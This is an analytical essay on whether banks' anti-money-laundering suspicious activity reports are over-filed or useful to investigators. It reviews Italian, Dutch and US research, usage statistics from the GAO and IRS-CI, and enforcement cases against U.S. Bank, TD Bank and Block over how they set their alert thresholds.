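Before the inspections, these banks had probably been missing activity that was worth reporting. If inspections had only made them nervous, most of the extra reports should have been weak. If all of them had been weak, the share of reports with a high rating would have dropped from about 50% to about 42%. The researchers estimate that the share rose by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so a drop that large is unlikely.

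Nearly all of the effect came from banks that the authorities went on to discipline, through measures ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Discipline added about four reports per quarter, while an inspection without consequences added about one, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the 192 inspections that led to discipline, 77 did so because of faults in the bank's reporting. So the authorities seem to have put pressure mainly on banks with weak controls, and those banks responded with useful reports. In Takáts's model, this would fit banks that may have first faced fines too low to make them monitor properly. The study does not show how a bank that was already careful would respond to the same pressure, which is the case where his model predicts over-reporting.

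Italian banks rate the risk of each report when they file it, and changes in these ratings look more like metric gaming. After an inspection, reports that the bank rated high-risk rose by 17%, while those it rated low-risk rose by only 7%. The FIU saw no clear change in the mix of high- and low-risk reports. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either sincerely believed they were finding more serious cases or wanted to give that impression. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the banks were making their ratings unreliable, when the FIU could otherwise have used them to decide which reports to read first.

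The researchers all worked at the Bank of Italy or its FIU. These two bodies carried out the inspections, and the FIU also supplied the ratings. The result is still useful evidence, but ratings from an outside reviewer would make it more convincing. The main comparison also covers only the quarter after the inspection, so the banks may have returned to their earlier behaviour later.

### Two kinds of error after a change in the rules

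Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about Italy in a period a few years earlier. In 2009 Italy moved from fixed reporting criteria to a system in which banks judge the risk themselves. The researchers studied how this change affected both false reports and missed laundering.

They used the share of reports that the FIU dismissed to estimate how many were false. The FIU dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010. They interpreted this increase as evidence that banks were over-reporting. The share was lower in 2011 (4.0%) and 2012 (5.4%), which they attribute to a new computer system at the FIU.

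If a new computer system can cut the dismissal rate by two-thirds, the rate depends on the FIU as well as on the banks, which makes it an awkward measure of over-reporting. The share of incoming reports that the FIU had not analysed rose from 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2011, then fell back to 8% in 2012. When more than a third of reports are waiting, the dismissal rate depends partly on which ones the analysts pick up first. The number of reports relative to banking activity rose in every year of the study, including the years when dismissals fell.

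The researchers had no data on missed laundering, so they inferred it from their model by tracking the banks' cutoff for evidence. For each of 103 provinces, they calculated the ratios of reports to recorded crimes that generate money to launder, such as drug trafficking, fraud and extortion. They combined these ratios into a single index by factor analysis, a way of summarising several measures that move together. Reports per crime rose between 2009 and 2012, so they concluded that banks had lowered the cutoff and therefore missed fewer cases.

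Reports per recorded crime could also rise because banks bought better software or because the police recorded fewer crimes. The researchers say they relied "exclusively" on the model for missed cases, so that half of the result is predicted, not measured. The first half is more solid, since something did go wrong with the quality or handling of reports in the first two years.

The two Italian studies need not conflict. Banks may well have over-reported while they were learning the new rules, and some may have been under-reporting when the inspectors arrived in 2012.

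### The Dutch exception

Unger and van Waarden base their view that Dutch banks did not over-report mainly on two trends around 2005, when the Dutch rules changed. Dutch firms filed 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007, excluding money transfers. The rate fell from 3,102 reports per million inhabitants to 1,532, below the American figure of 2,152. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

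They attribute the contrast with the United States to a difference in legal culture, and fines are a large part of that difference. American regulators had fined individual banks between $24 million and $80 million. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors received only about 75 cases a year. They settled three-quarters of these themselves, with fines of between €175 and €11,250. The Dutch authorities had also drawn up the new reporting criteria with the banks' trade association. A Dutch bank that was unsure about a customer risked little by not reporting, and it saved the cost of a report.

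The quality of Dutch bank reports looks good too. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the FIU then decides which of them are suspicious. In 2007 the FIU classed 48% of the banks' 5,900 reports as suspicious, compared with 22% of those from money-transfer firms. However, the FIU used police files, tax records and other government data that no bank could see, so the 48% partly reflects the FIU's own work. Unger and van Waarden give these percentages for only one year, so the figures cannot show an improvement.

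The fall in reports is less impressive than it first appears. It excludes money transfers, which made up 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007. With transfers included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040. Excluding them is defensible, because two large transfer companies had just come under the reporting duty and most of their transactions were too small to require a report in the US. But in 2005 the government had also raised the amount at which banks must report certain transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000. The law therefore no longer required some of the missing reports, and their disappearance is not evidence of how cautious the banks were. The change in convictions may simply reflect prosecutors getting used to the offence of money laundering, which had been separate in the Dutch penal code only since 2001.

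The exception did not last. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later wrote that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks "has risen sharply", and that its legal powers over banks had expanded over the years. Legal culture changes slowly, so if Dutch bankers reported little in 2007 and a great deal later, pressure from supervisors probably matters more than national character. The increase fits the crying wolf model, although better detection or more laundering could also have caused it.

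### When more reports mean a laxer bank

The two explanations so far for a high number of reports are diligence and fear. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues propose a third for the United States: a bank with weak controls ends up with many criminal customers, so it files many reports.

In their model, a bank chooses between two policies. Under the strict policy, it reports every new customer who looks bad or about whom it has learned nothing either way. Under the lax policy, it reports only those who look bad. Criminals learn which banks are lax from the questions staff ask or from one another, and take their money there. Suppose a strict bank has 100 criminal customers and reports 80% of them, while a lax bank has 200 and reports 50%. The lax bank files more reports on criminals, 100 against 80, but leaves 100 unreported, against 20 at the strict bank.

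A bank that earns little from ordinary business has more reason to be lax, since it needs the customers and has less to lose from a ruinous fine. The researchers tested this with county-level counts of laundering reports from 2013 onwards. Counties where banks faced more competition or made lower profits did have more reports. The link with competition was fairly strong, as a one-standard-deviation difference in deposit concentration went with a difference of 11 to 16% in reports. The same size of difference in return on assets, the most familiar measure of profit, went with a difference of less than 2%.

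Banks might earn less in places with more crime, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Gao and colleagues used the boom in shale oil and gas. Banks with branches in drilling regions received a windfall of deposits unrelated to crime in the other counties they served. In those other counties, a typical difference in banks' exposure to the boom was associated with 4 to 9% fewer reports. The main results also held when the researchers accounted for reports from casinos and money-transfer firms, which should rise and fall with local crime.

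This is good evidence that a bank's finances affect how many reports it files, but weaker evidence about the reason. Gao and colleagues considered whether struggling banks file more reports as a hedge against fines, which would be defensive filing. They reasoned that, if so, more reports should not be followed by more penalties. But counties with more reports went on to have a larger share of deposits in banks that regulators had penalised for money laundering violations. However, a bank that expects trouble with its regulator also has good reason to file more reports before any penalty, so either defensive filing or more criminal customers could explain the result.

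The same doubt affects their statistical estimate of what banks leave unreported. They infer this from reports and penalties, which are observable, by assuming that a bank with more unreported crime is more likely to be penalised. They estimate that a fall in return on assets of 0.1 percentage points makes a bank about 12% less likely to report a suspicious transaction. If penalties depend more on which banks regulators are watching than on how much crime goes unreported, the estimate is unreliable.

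The strict bank in *Dirty Money* reports customers it knows nothing about, which Fox would have called defensive filing. Gao and colleagues disagree with Takáts because they assume that the regulator investigates every report and catches every criminal among them, so in their model an extra report never makes the others less useful. Takáts assumes that investigation is costly and that needless reports leave fewer resources for the rest. With millions of reports a year, his assumption is more realistic for the United States. Even so, Gao and colleagues may be right that some of those reports come from banks that criminals prefer.

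### Why a count cannot settle it

The number of reports a bank files can be written as

R = Lt + If,

where *L* is the number of launderers among its customers, *t* the share of them it reports, *I* the number of innocent customers and *f* the share of those it reports. The bank knows only *R* and its total number of customers, and many combinations of the other quantities give the same *R*.

Suppose the invented bank with 100,000 accounts and 50 launderers files 100 reports one year, on 20 of the launderers and 80 innocent customers, and 120 reports the next. The table lists four possible reasons for the increase.

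| | Launderers | Launderers reported | Innocent customers reported | Reports | Guilty share of reports | Launderers missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 50 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% | 30 |
| More crime | 100 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 33% | 60 |
| Better detection | 50 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 33% | 10 |
| More caution | 50 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 17% | 30 |
| Laxer controls that attract launderers | 200 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% | 140 |

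The guilty share falls only in the row for caution, so it can distinguish caution from the other rows, but it can't distinguish more crime from better detection. The fall might be smaller in a real bank, because a bank that became more cautious would probably also catch a few more launderers. The last row is the most worrying, because a regulator who ranked banks by the quality of their reports would put that bank first, even though it missed by far the most launderers.

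We could distinguish these cases with two more kinds of data. The first is a measure of report quality that does not depend on the bank or the FIU's backlog. Each year, independent reviewers could rate a random sample of reports by the same criteria, without knowing which bank filed them. The Law Commission's sample is a start, but it cannot show a trend.

The other is an estimate of what banks miss. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues point out that the police sometimes discover laundering while investigating other crimes, and that members of criminal organisations sometimes confess how they did it. Researchers could count how many of the launderers found in these ways their banks had already reported. If the banks had reported 20 out of 50, that would suggest a recall of 40%. The estimate would probably be too high, because launderers who are caught may be clumsier than those who get away.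 It would also have to leave out cases in which a bank's report had helped the police.

Even with both measures, it would be unclear whether fear of the regulator had caused a change. Gara and colleagues had to assume that their adjustments captured every relevant difference between inspected banks and the rest. An authority could avoid that assumption by randomly choosing which of a group of similar banks to inspect first. It could then compare the banks already inspected with those still waiting, and have reviewers rate the additional reports. This need not require extra inspections, since the authority has to visit the banks in some order anyway.

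## How useful are the reports to investigators?

Over-reporting would do less harm if investigators used most of the reports banks send them. American figures for the share used range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because they measure different things.

Suppose a café owner's cash deposits led a bank to file a SAR, and a detective is investigating a drug dealer who often meets people at the café. She searches FinCEN's database for the café, opens the report and copies down an account number. The report has helped her, but the bank will not find out unless she asks it for documents. A count of opened reports would include this one, but a count of cases that began with a report would not, because she already had a case. A count of cases with a report on the main suspect would also leave it out, because her main suspect is the dealer.

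| What the measure counts | Result | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| SARs that led police to contact the bank | 4% (median bank) | 2017 |
| CTRs that led police to contact the bank | 0.44% (average) | 2017 |
| CTRs that police opened through FinCEN's search portal | 5.4% | FY2014–2023 |
| Criminal cases at the US tax agency that began with a report | 11.7% | FY2025 |
| Criminal cases at the US tax agency with a report on the main suspect | 88.6% | FY2025 |
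| Surveyed database users who find the data valuable | 91% | FY2025 |

The figures for contacts and opened reports are shares of all reports, while the tax agency's figures are shares of its cases. There are millions of reports and only thousands of cases, so nearly every case could involve a report even if very few reports led to one.

### How often do police contact the bank?

The best-known figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their industry group. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. They also filed more than 5.2 million CTRs. The banks that record law enforcement inquiries had received them about a median of 4% of their SARs and an average of 0.44% of their CTRs.

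The 4% is the rate at the median bank, but people often misquote it as the share of all SARs. A later release from the Bank Policy Institute itself says that 4% of all 640,000 SARs resulted in any follow-up, and the American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, a think tank's primer, makes much the same claim. For example, if three banks file 100,000, 10,000 and 5,000 SARs, and police ask about 2%, 4% and 10% of them respectively, the median is 4%, but police have asked about only 2,900 of the 115,000 reports, or 2.5%. With different banks, the overall share could be above 4%. The figure also leaves out banks that don't log inquiries.

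Inquiries are also a poor measure of use. An investigator can read a SAR in the database without telling the bank, so many useful reports never produce an inquiry. A subpoena about a customer may also have nothing to do with the bank's report, and the bank usually can't tell whether it does. The survey is good evidence that banks rarely hear from investigators, but not that investigators ignore 96% of SARs.

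### How many cash reports does anyone open?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that police agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 9 million, or 5.4%, of the 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Allowing more time makes little difference, since police had opened 5.7% of reports within three years of filing and 7.6% of those from 2014 by the end of 2023.

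However, several federal agencies download the reports into their own systems, and the 5.4% does not count reports opened there. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data, 61.4 million of them by agencies with this kind of access. GAO could combine data from the portal and internal systems only for 2023, when agencies opened about 4 million CTRs from the previous ten years, less than 3% of the total. The share of CTRs opened at least once by either route is therefore unknown, but probably above 5.4%.

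The number of times reports are opened is an imperfect measure of how much investigators use them. It can overstate use, because one internal system records an access whenever an agent loads a page that includes the report, and portal users can download 5,000 reports at once. It can also understate use, because portal users can read some details in the search results without opening a report. Police opened 52% of CTRs that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs, probably because a report with more names matches more searches. Some officials told GAO that these long reports were hard to interpret and produced false matches.

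Banks have some discretion even over CTRs, because they may exempt certain low-risk businesses. Large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom did so, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing. These filings resemble defensive filing, since the banks could lawfully omit them. Smaller banks said they seldom used exemptions because few of their customers qualified. Restaurants and petrol stations are among the businesses that banks report most often, yet police opened only about 1.5% of the CTRs on them in 2023.

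### Would a higher cash threshold lose anything?

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023 the equivalent was about $72,880. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut it by 65% in 2023.

Police agencies mostly oppose raising the threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs). In GAO's survey of the 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, 60% of which replied, an estimated 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime. But 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead of CTRs, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

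The strongest objection came from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax agency's detective branch, which told GAO that raising the CTR threshold would seriously damage its work. IRS-CI's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that in 46% of new investigations the main suspect had a CTR below $20,000. However, about two-thirds of all CTRs are below that amount, so many suspects would probably have one even if small CTRs were useless. Some of these suspects also have larger CTRs, which agents would still find. A better test would count the cases in which a small CTR supplied information that no other record did.

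The number of reports opened also does not measure any effect on criminals' behaviour. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals change how they handle cash to avoid CTRs, and many said this makes them easier to catch. Banks noted more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year in their SARs between 2019 and 2023, but some of the customers involved may just dislike giving out personal details. Banks told GAO that uncomfortable customers sometimes split a deposit to avoid the form.

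GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused CTRs by raising the threshold or widening exemptions, and FinCEN agreed. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress pressed FinCEN in June 2026 to raise the thresholds for both CTRs and SARs. The Treasury is considering an increase and might also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS.

### Do reports start cases?

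In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI) began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of these, 89.3% began with a SAR, 9.2% with a CTR and 1.5% with a form that businesses file when a customer pays them a large sum in cash. About 10.4% of all new investigations therefore began with a SAR. The *IRS-CI Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 2,792 new investigations, so about 327 began with a report, including about 292 with a SAR and 30 with a CTR. Just over half of the 2,792 concerned non-tax crimes, such as money laundering and drug trafficking.

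The crying wolf problem arises mainly when investigators are looking for new cases, because that is when needless reports get in the way. IRS-CI leads or takes part in teams across 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to look for reports worth pursuing. These teams seized assets worth $385 million over three years, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026). A former IRS-CI agent, writing in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, remembers that many SARs described cash deposits or unusual but lawful behaviour and left out information that investigators needed. That is one person's recollection, but it matches what the Law Commission's reviewers found in Britain.

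The much higher figure, 88.6%, is the share of new investigations with at least one report on the main suspect. A SAR existed in 79.7% of investigations and a CTR in 66.8%. The agency's press release describes the reports as "used" in nearly all its investigations, but its metrics show only that agents searched the database in 94% of cases and that a report on the main suspect existed in 88.6%. Neither figure shows whether the reports gave agents new information.

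Some overlap between reports and investigations would occur even if the reports were useless. Banks filed CTRs on nearly 11 million business customers in 2023, so an agent who investigates a shop for unpaid tax will often find one. Chance is a less likely explanation for SARs, which cover far fewer people. But a SAR can result from an investigation rather than prompt it, because a bank that receives a subpoena may then file one. The agency could largely settle this by publishing how many of the SARs were filed before the investigation opened.

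For fiscal years 2023 to 2025, IRS-CI also reports a 98% conviction rate in cases with a report on the main suspect. Its overall rate in 2025 was 89%. If both figures used the same method and the same mix of cases, the conviction rate in cases without a report would be only about 19%, which is hard to believe. The agency probably calculates the two rates differently, so the gap is not evidence that reports help win convictions.

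The FBI's figures are vaguer. FinCEN reports that in fiscal year 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" SARs or other reports, indicted 4,727 and saw 2,795 convicted. The share of active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR was 15.1% in international terrorism, 38.8% in complex financial crime and 47.6% in drug-related organised crime. Reports therefore seem to overlap most with crimes that produce a lot of money. FinCEN does not explain what counts as a tie or say how many of these investigations began with a report.

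### Could a warrant do the same job?

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares all the reports filed in fiscal year 2025 with the IRS-CI investigations they started and with estimated compliance costs of $59 billion a year. Anthony argues that these numbers justify ending the Bank Secrecy Act.

The comparison contains some mistakes. Anthony says that 11.7% of investigations began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, but the correct shares are 10.4% and 1.1%. The figure of 275 is 10.4% of an estimated 2,631 investigations, so it leaves out those that began with other reports. Using the actual total gives 327. These corrections change the result only slightly.

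A larger problem is that the 28.7 million reports go to a database that hundreds of agencies use, while the 275 investigations come from only one of them. Three-quarters of the reports are routine CTRs. Anthony also makes a more generous estimate by assuming that reports led to all 5,957 FBI arrests, and gets one arrest for about every 4,800 reports. But this also covers only one agency, and no one has published a total for all the agencies.

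Anthony's legal argument is stronger than the arithmetic. The government justifies requiring banks to report customers by saying that crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthony argues that if the reports mostly help after the police already have a suspect, the police could get the same records with a warrant, and banks would not have to send the government information about millions of innocent people. Anthony also recounts a remark by William Fox, the former FinCEN director who complained of defensive filing in 2004. Fox said that when he asked what the FBI used the data for, he was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

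The case for keeping the archive is that investigators often do not know which bank to ask for records. Searching the archive by name can identify the bank, which they need to know before they can seek a warrant for the right records. About three-quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey considered the account information in CTRs very important. IRS-CI officials also told GAO that a CTR may identify the person who carried the cash for a business, whereas the bank's ordinary records may not.

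GAO's survey gives some support to both sides. An estimated 91% of agencies could have used bank records instead of CTRs, but only 51% could have done so with similar efficiency. For the other 40%, the archive saves time and effort. The question did not cover SARs, which also contain an analyst's account of why the activity looked suspicious, something a warrant for bank statements would not provide. On this evidence, the archive is useful beyond the cases it starts, mostly because it makes investigations faster. Whether this justifies the cost and the loss of privacy is a political judgement that cannot be settled with usage figures.

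### What do the users say?

About 1,400 database users answered FinCEN's satisfaction survey in fiscal year 2025. Of those who search the data, 91% found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, 90% said it helped to identify new leads and 86% said it was used to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns in a footnote that the response rate was below 80% and that it had not checked whether people who did not reply would have answered differently. People who find the database useful are probably more likely to reply. GAO had already judged the surveys behind this measure unreliable.

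The 86% is a share of the people surveyed, whereas the 11.7% is the share of IRS-CI investigations that began with a report. The two figures can both be true, though Anthony sees a conflict between them. For example, if ten agents each open ten cases a year, including one because of a report, all ten can truthfully say that reports have helped them open a case, even though reports started only 10% of the cases.

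GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) describes a more careful survey of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. More than 72% had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. Investigators who used them found them relevant most often for identifying new subjects or expanding an existing case. This is better evidence that many investigators use the reports, but it still doesn't show what they would have missed without them.

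Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. This much-quoted figure is now old, and it combines countries with very different systems. Dutch firms, for instance, report transactions that are merely unusual, so a low share would mean something different there than in a country where firms report only what they suspect.

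### How far does use measure crime prevented?

None of these figures measures the effect of the reports, which is the difference between how much crime happens with them and how much would happen without them. Suppose an agency opens 100 cases, of which 12 began with a report and another 77 had a report on the main suspect. If the reports made a difference to all of the first 12 and to 10 of the 77, they mattered in 22% of cases, which is almost twice the 12% figure and about a quarter of the 89% figure. The true number could also be lower than 12, because the police might have discovered some of these crimes anyway.

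A report may be essential to a case that prevents little crime because another launderer takes over the business. But the reporting system may also deter people who never appear in any case. Researchers cannot easily trace reports to their results. Only an estimated 13% of the agencies in GAO's 2024 survey tracked their use of CTRs, and of the 23 that described how, only two mentioned outcomes. In February 2024, GAO found that there were no comprehensive government-wide data on the results of efforts against illicit finance.

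How often investigators use reports is still a better proxy for usefulness than the number filed, because a report that nobody reads can hardly help to solve a crime. But banks could easily game this measure if regulators rewarded them for it. One large bank told GAO that it had seen currency transaction reports (CTRs) with more than 750 parties, which it splits into separate reports by region. Police open long reports far more often, even though some investigators find them hard to use, so the bank would score better by leaving these reports whole if examiners graded it on how often police opened its reports.

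## How have alert thresholds been set to suit the bank?

Most reports begin with an alert, so a bank's alert thresholds largely determine which customers it can report. They also determine how many analysts it needs. A bank that raises a threshold saves money immediately, while the suspicious activity it misses may never be discovered. Official orders against two US banks and a payments company describe what happened when firms chose their settings with cost in mind, or with little thought.

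### What a higher threshold costs

Threshold tuning means adjusting these settings, ideally so that analysts see fewer worthless alerts without missing much. Suppose a bank has 1,000 cases this year that deserve a report, and its analysts recognise every such case they see. The bank is choosing between a loose setting and a tight one.

| | Loose setting | Tight setting | Alerts dropped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
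| Alerts | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Reportable cases among them | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Alert yield | 6% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Recall | 60% | 40% | |

The tight setting looks like an improvement in the bank's own files because they show fewer alerts and a higher yield, but not the fall in recall.

The bank might still have good reasons to choose the tight setting. One in 30 of the dropped alerts is a reportable case, so if an analyst needs half an hour per alert, finding those 200 cases takes 3,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for two people. Those two people might catch more by watching a kind of payment the bank does not yet monitor. But one in 30 is not far below the one SAR per 25 alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey of large banks. To choose sensibly, the bank needs at least a rough idea of how many cases it would miss.

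### Testing below the line

Below-the-line testing provides that estimate. Staff investigate a random sample of the activity just under the threshold as if it had raised alerts, and count how many cases deserve a report. A sample of 200 from the 6,000 dropped alerts should contain about seven such cases, since 200/30 is 6.7. Each sampled alert represents 30 dropped alerts, so finding seven cases would give an estimate of about 210 lost reports.

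This estimate is rough because it depends on which alerts happen to be sampled. A sample of 200 would usually contain between 2 and 12 reportable cases, which would put the estimated loss anywhere from 60 to 360 cases. A sample of 800 would narrow the range to about 125 to 275. Even the smaller sample would almost certainly reveal a problem, because the chance that it contains no reportable cases is about one in a thousand. But if a bank tests 200 dropped alerts and finds no reportable cases, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, or 90 cases in 6,000.

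The test also cannot find the 400 cases that even the loose setting missed, because they are not among the dropped alerts. To estimate how many such cases there are, the bank would need a random sample of everything that raised no alert. Below-the-line testing therefore measures how many more cases are missed when the threshold changes, which is easier than measuring recall.

### U.S. Bank matched its alerts to its staff

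In 2012 U.S. Bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 people to investigate alerts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank limited alerts to the number these people could handle. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it configured its monitoring software to raise a set number of alerts each month. It also capped the number of alerts from the six rules, out of 22, that produced the most.

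Unlike an ordinary threshold, a cap makes a customer's chance of review depend on other customers' scores. Suppose a bank scores its customers from 0 to 100 and reviews the 1,000 highest scores each month. The thousandth score might be 70 in a quiet month and 80 in a busy one. A customer who scores 75 in both months is reviewed only in the quiet one, although her behaviour is the same. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) contrasts U.S. Bank's fixed monthly number with a threshold based on risk, under which alerts would have risen and fallen with the activity.

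The bank also blocked new alerts on any account that had raised one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. In 2013 a limited review of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

U.S. Bank knew that the caps left suspicious transactions uninvestigated. Between 2007 and April 2012, its staff regularly investigated samples of activity just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Management ended the tests instead, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept revealing the problem. The bank's AML officer had warned the chief compliance officer in 2009 that a "regulator could very easily argue" that such results called for more alerts.

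The workload figure looked good because the number of alerts stayed in line with the number of investigators. The bank concealed how it had achieved this. Its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had warned it several times against setting its monitoring to match its staffing levels. Compliance employees avoided volunteering information to regulators, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions. The officer also deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The OCC had recommended an independent check of the software, but the employee who managed the software wrote the reviews himself and asked a colleague to sign them.

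In 2014 a consultant working for the bank examined 68 accounts that the limits had excluded the year before and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). After the OCC issued an order in October 2015, the bank searched old transactions for suspicious activity it had missed. Its reviews of the alert limits led to 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million. Further reviews, mainly of high-risk customers and of cash transfers through an outside firm, brought the total to 2,121 SARs on more than $700 million. Each review covered only six-month periods, so the full number was probably much higher.

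These searches raised over 24,000 alerts, and about 9% led to a SAR, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The gap is unsurprising because the tests covered only activity closest to the limits, while the later searches were broader. Some of the late SARs may also have been defensive, since a bank under investigation has a strong reason to report doubtful cases. Defensive reporting is less likely to have inflated the 50% figure, which came from the bank's own staff when their managers would have preferred a lower number.

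The bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, settled with federal prosecutors for $528 million. The settlement also covered the bank's dealings with a payday lender, so the alert caps account for only part of it. The prosecutors credited a $75 million OCC penalty toward that sum, so U.S. Bancorp paid them $453 million. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but accepted $70 million on top of the settlement, bringing the three payments to $598 million. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000.

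### TD Bank left most transactions unmonitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not monitor most of its transactions with its automated system, so it did not need to cap alerts. *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), which sets out the Justice Department's criminal charges, states that the system excluded 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The excluded transactions included almost all domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and transfers between TD accounts.

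Many of these transactions were wages and household bills, so the 92% does not mean that TD missed 92% of suspicious activity. A bank could defensibly monitor low-risk payments less closely, but TD had no systematic analysis to support its choice. It had rated domestic electronic transfers as medium risk since 2012, largely because it did not monitor them, and managers rejected or ignored repeated proposals to start monitoring them.

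TD expected every department to keep its budget flat, a policy its managers called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on AML in the US in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26% in that time. The global head of AML and the officer in charge of the US programme were the two people best placed to ask for more money, but both listed staying within budget as a success in their self-assessments.

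FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a meeting about which high-risk countries the software should watch, where managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could remove a country from the list when its risk fell, but could not add one when its risk rose. A review of the rules for cash machines found that adding every high-risk country would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%.

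TD's monitoring of the payment service Zelle is the clearest example of a control with little practical effect. In 2020 TD added Zelle payments to two rules written for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a personal account received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days. But Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a customer could trigger the sending rule only by using at least 90% of the 30-day limit within five days. The Justice Department concluded that the rules covered activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". In July 2021 TD told the OCC that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, and an examiner who counted the rules without checking their thresholds would have found nothing wrong.

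Later that year, TD put a proposal for a proper Zelle rule on hold, although its own staff had repeatedly described the gap. AML managers said the bank would add new rules only if there was an "exposed risk or regulatory need", and called other such work "regrettable spend". This is unusually direct evidence that the bank chose what to monitor partly out of fear of the regulator.

TD's managers also knew about the U.S. Bank case. According to the Justice Department, the officer in charge of the US programme told a committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below every threshold. But TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules between 2018 and 2022. Earlier tuning had focused on the share of alerts that became SARs and on reducing false positives, according to FinCEN. Both measures look better under the tight setting in the example of the 1,000 cases.

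In 2011, TD switched off a rule for large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time, and left it off for over a decade. Gaps like this helped Da Ying Sze and his associates move about $470 million through the bank, much of it in cash that he carried to the counter. He told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD's procedures were by far the most permissive. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, so better software alone might not have stopped him.

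Some of the laundering emerged through police inquiries and arrests. The full extent of the monitoring gap became clear in 2023, when TD was preparing to replace its software and a comparison showed how much more the new system would cover. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff, but it began to act only after one of its regulators found out, according to FinCEN.

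In October 2024, TD pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. It agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit another $452 million (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024). FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty. The authorities credited some payments against others, so the combined total was $3.1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). TD admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

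### Block fell behind, and set its levels without analysis

Block runs Cash App, a payment app that also handles bitcoin. The *Consent Order* (2025) from New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, describes how Block grew faster than its controls. Its backlog of unreviewed alerts rose from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. Block had underestimated how many alerts its new customers would generate, and new monitoring tools added more.

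Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 129 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after an alert, and sometimes more than a year. The 30-day legal deadline for filing does not limit how long an alert can wait for review, but Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days from the alert to recommend whether to file.

The order also criticises two settings for bitcoin. Block bought data from two vendors that trace payments between bitcoin wallets and estimate a wallet's exposure, meaning roughly how much of its money has links to a particular group. For one vendor's data, Block's system raised an alert only when a wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked payments automatically only when exposure exceeded 10%.

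NYDFS objected that sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to justify a level above zero. The second objection is stronger. Money passes through many hands, so a small trace of terrorism-connected funds in a wallet may be weak evidence about its owner, and a level of zero could stop payments to many innocent people. Block might have been able to defend 1% with evidence, but 10% would have been harder to defend.

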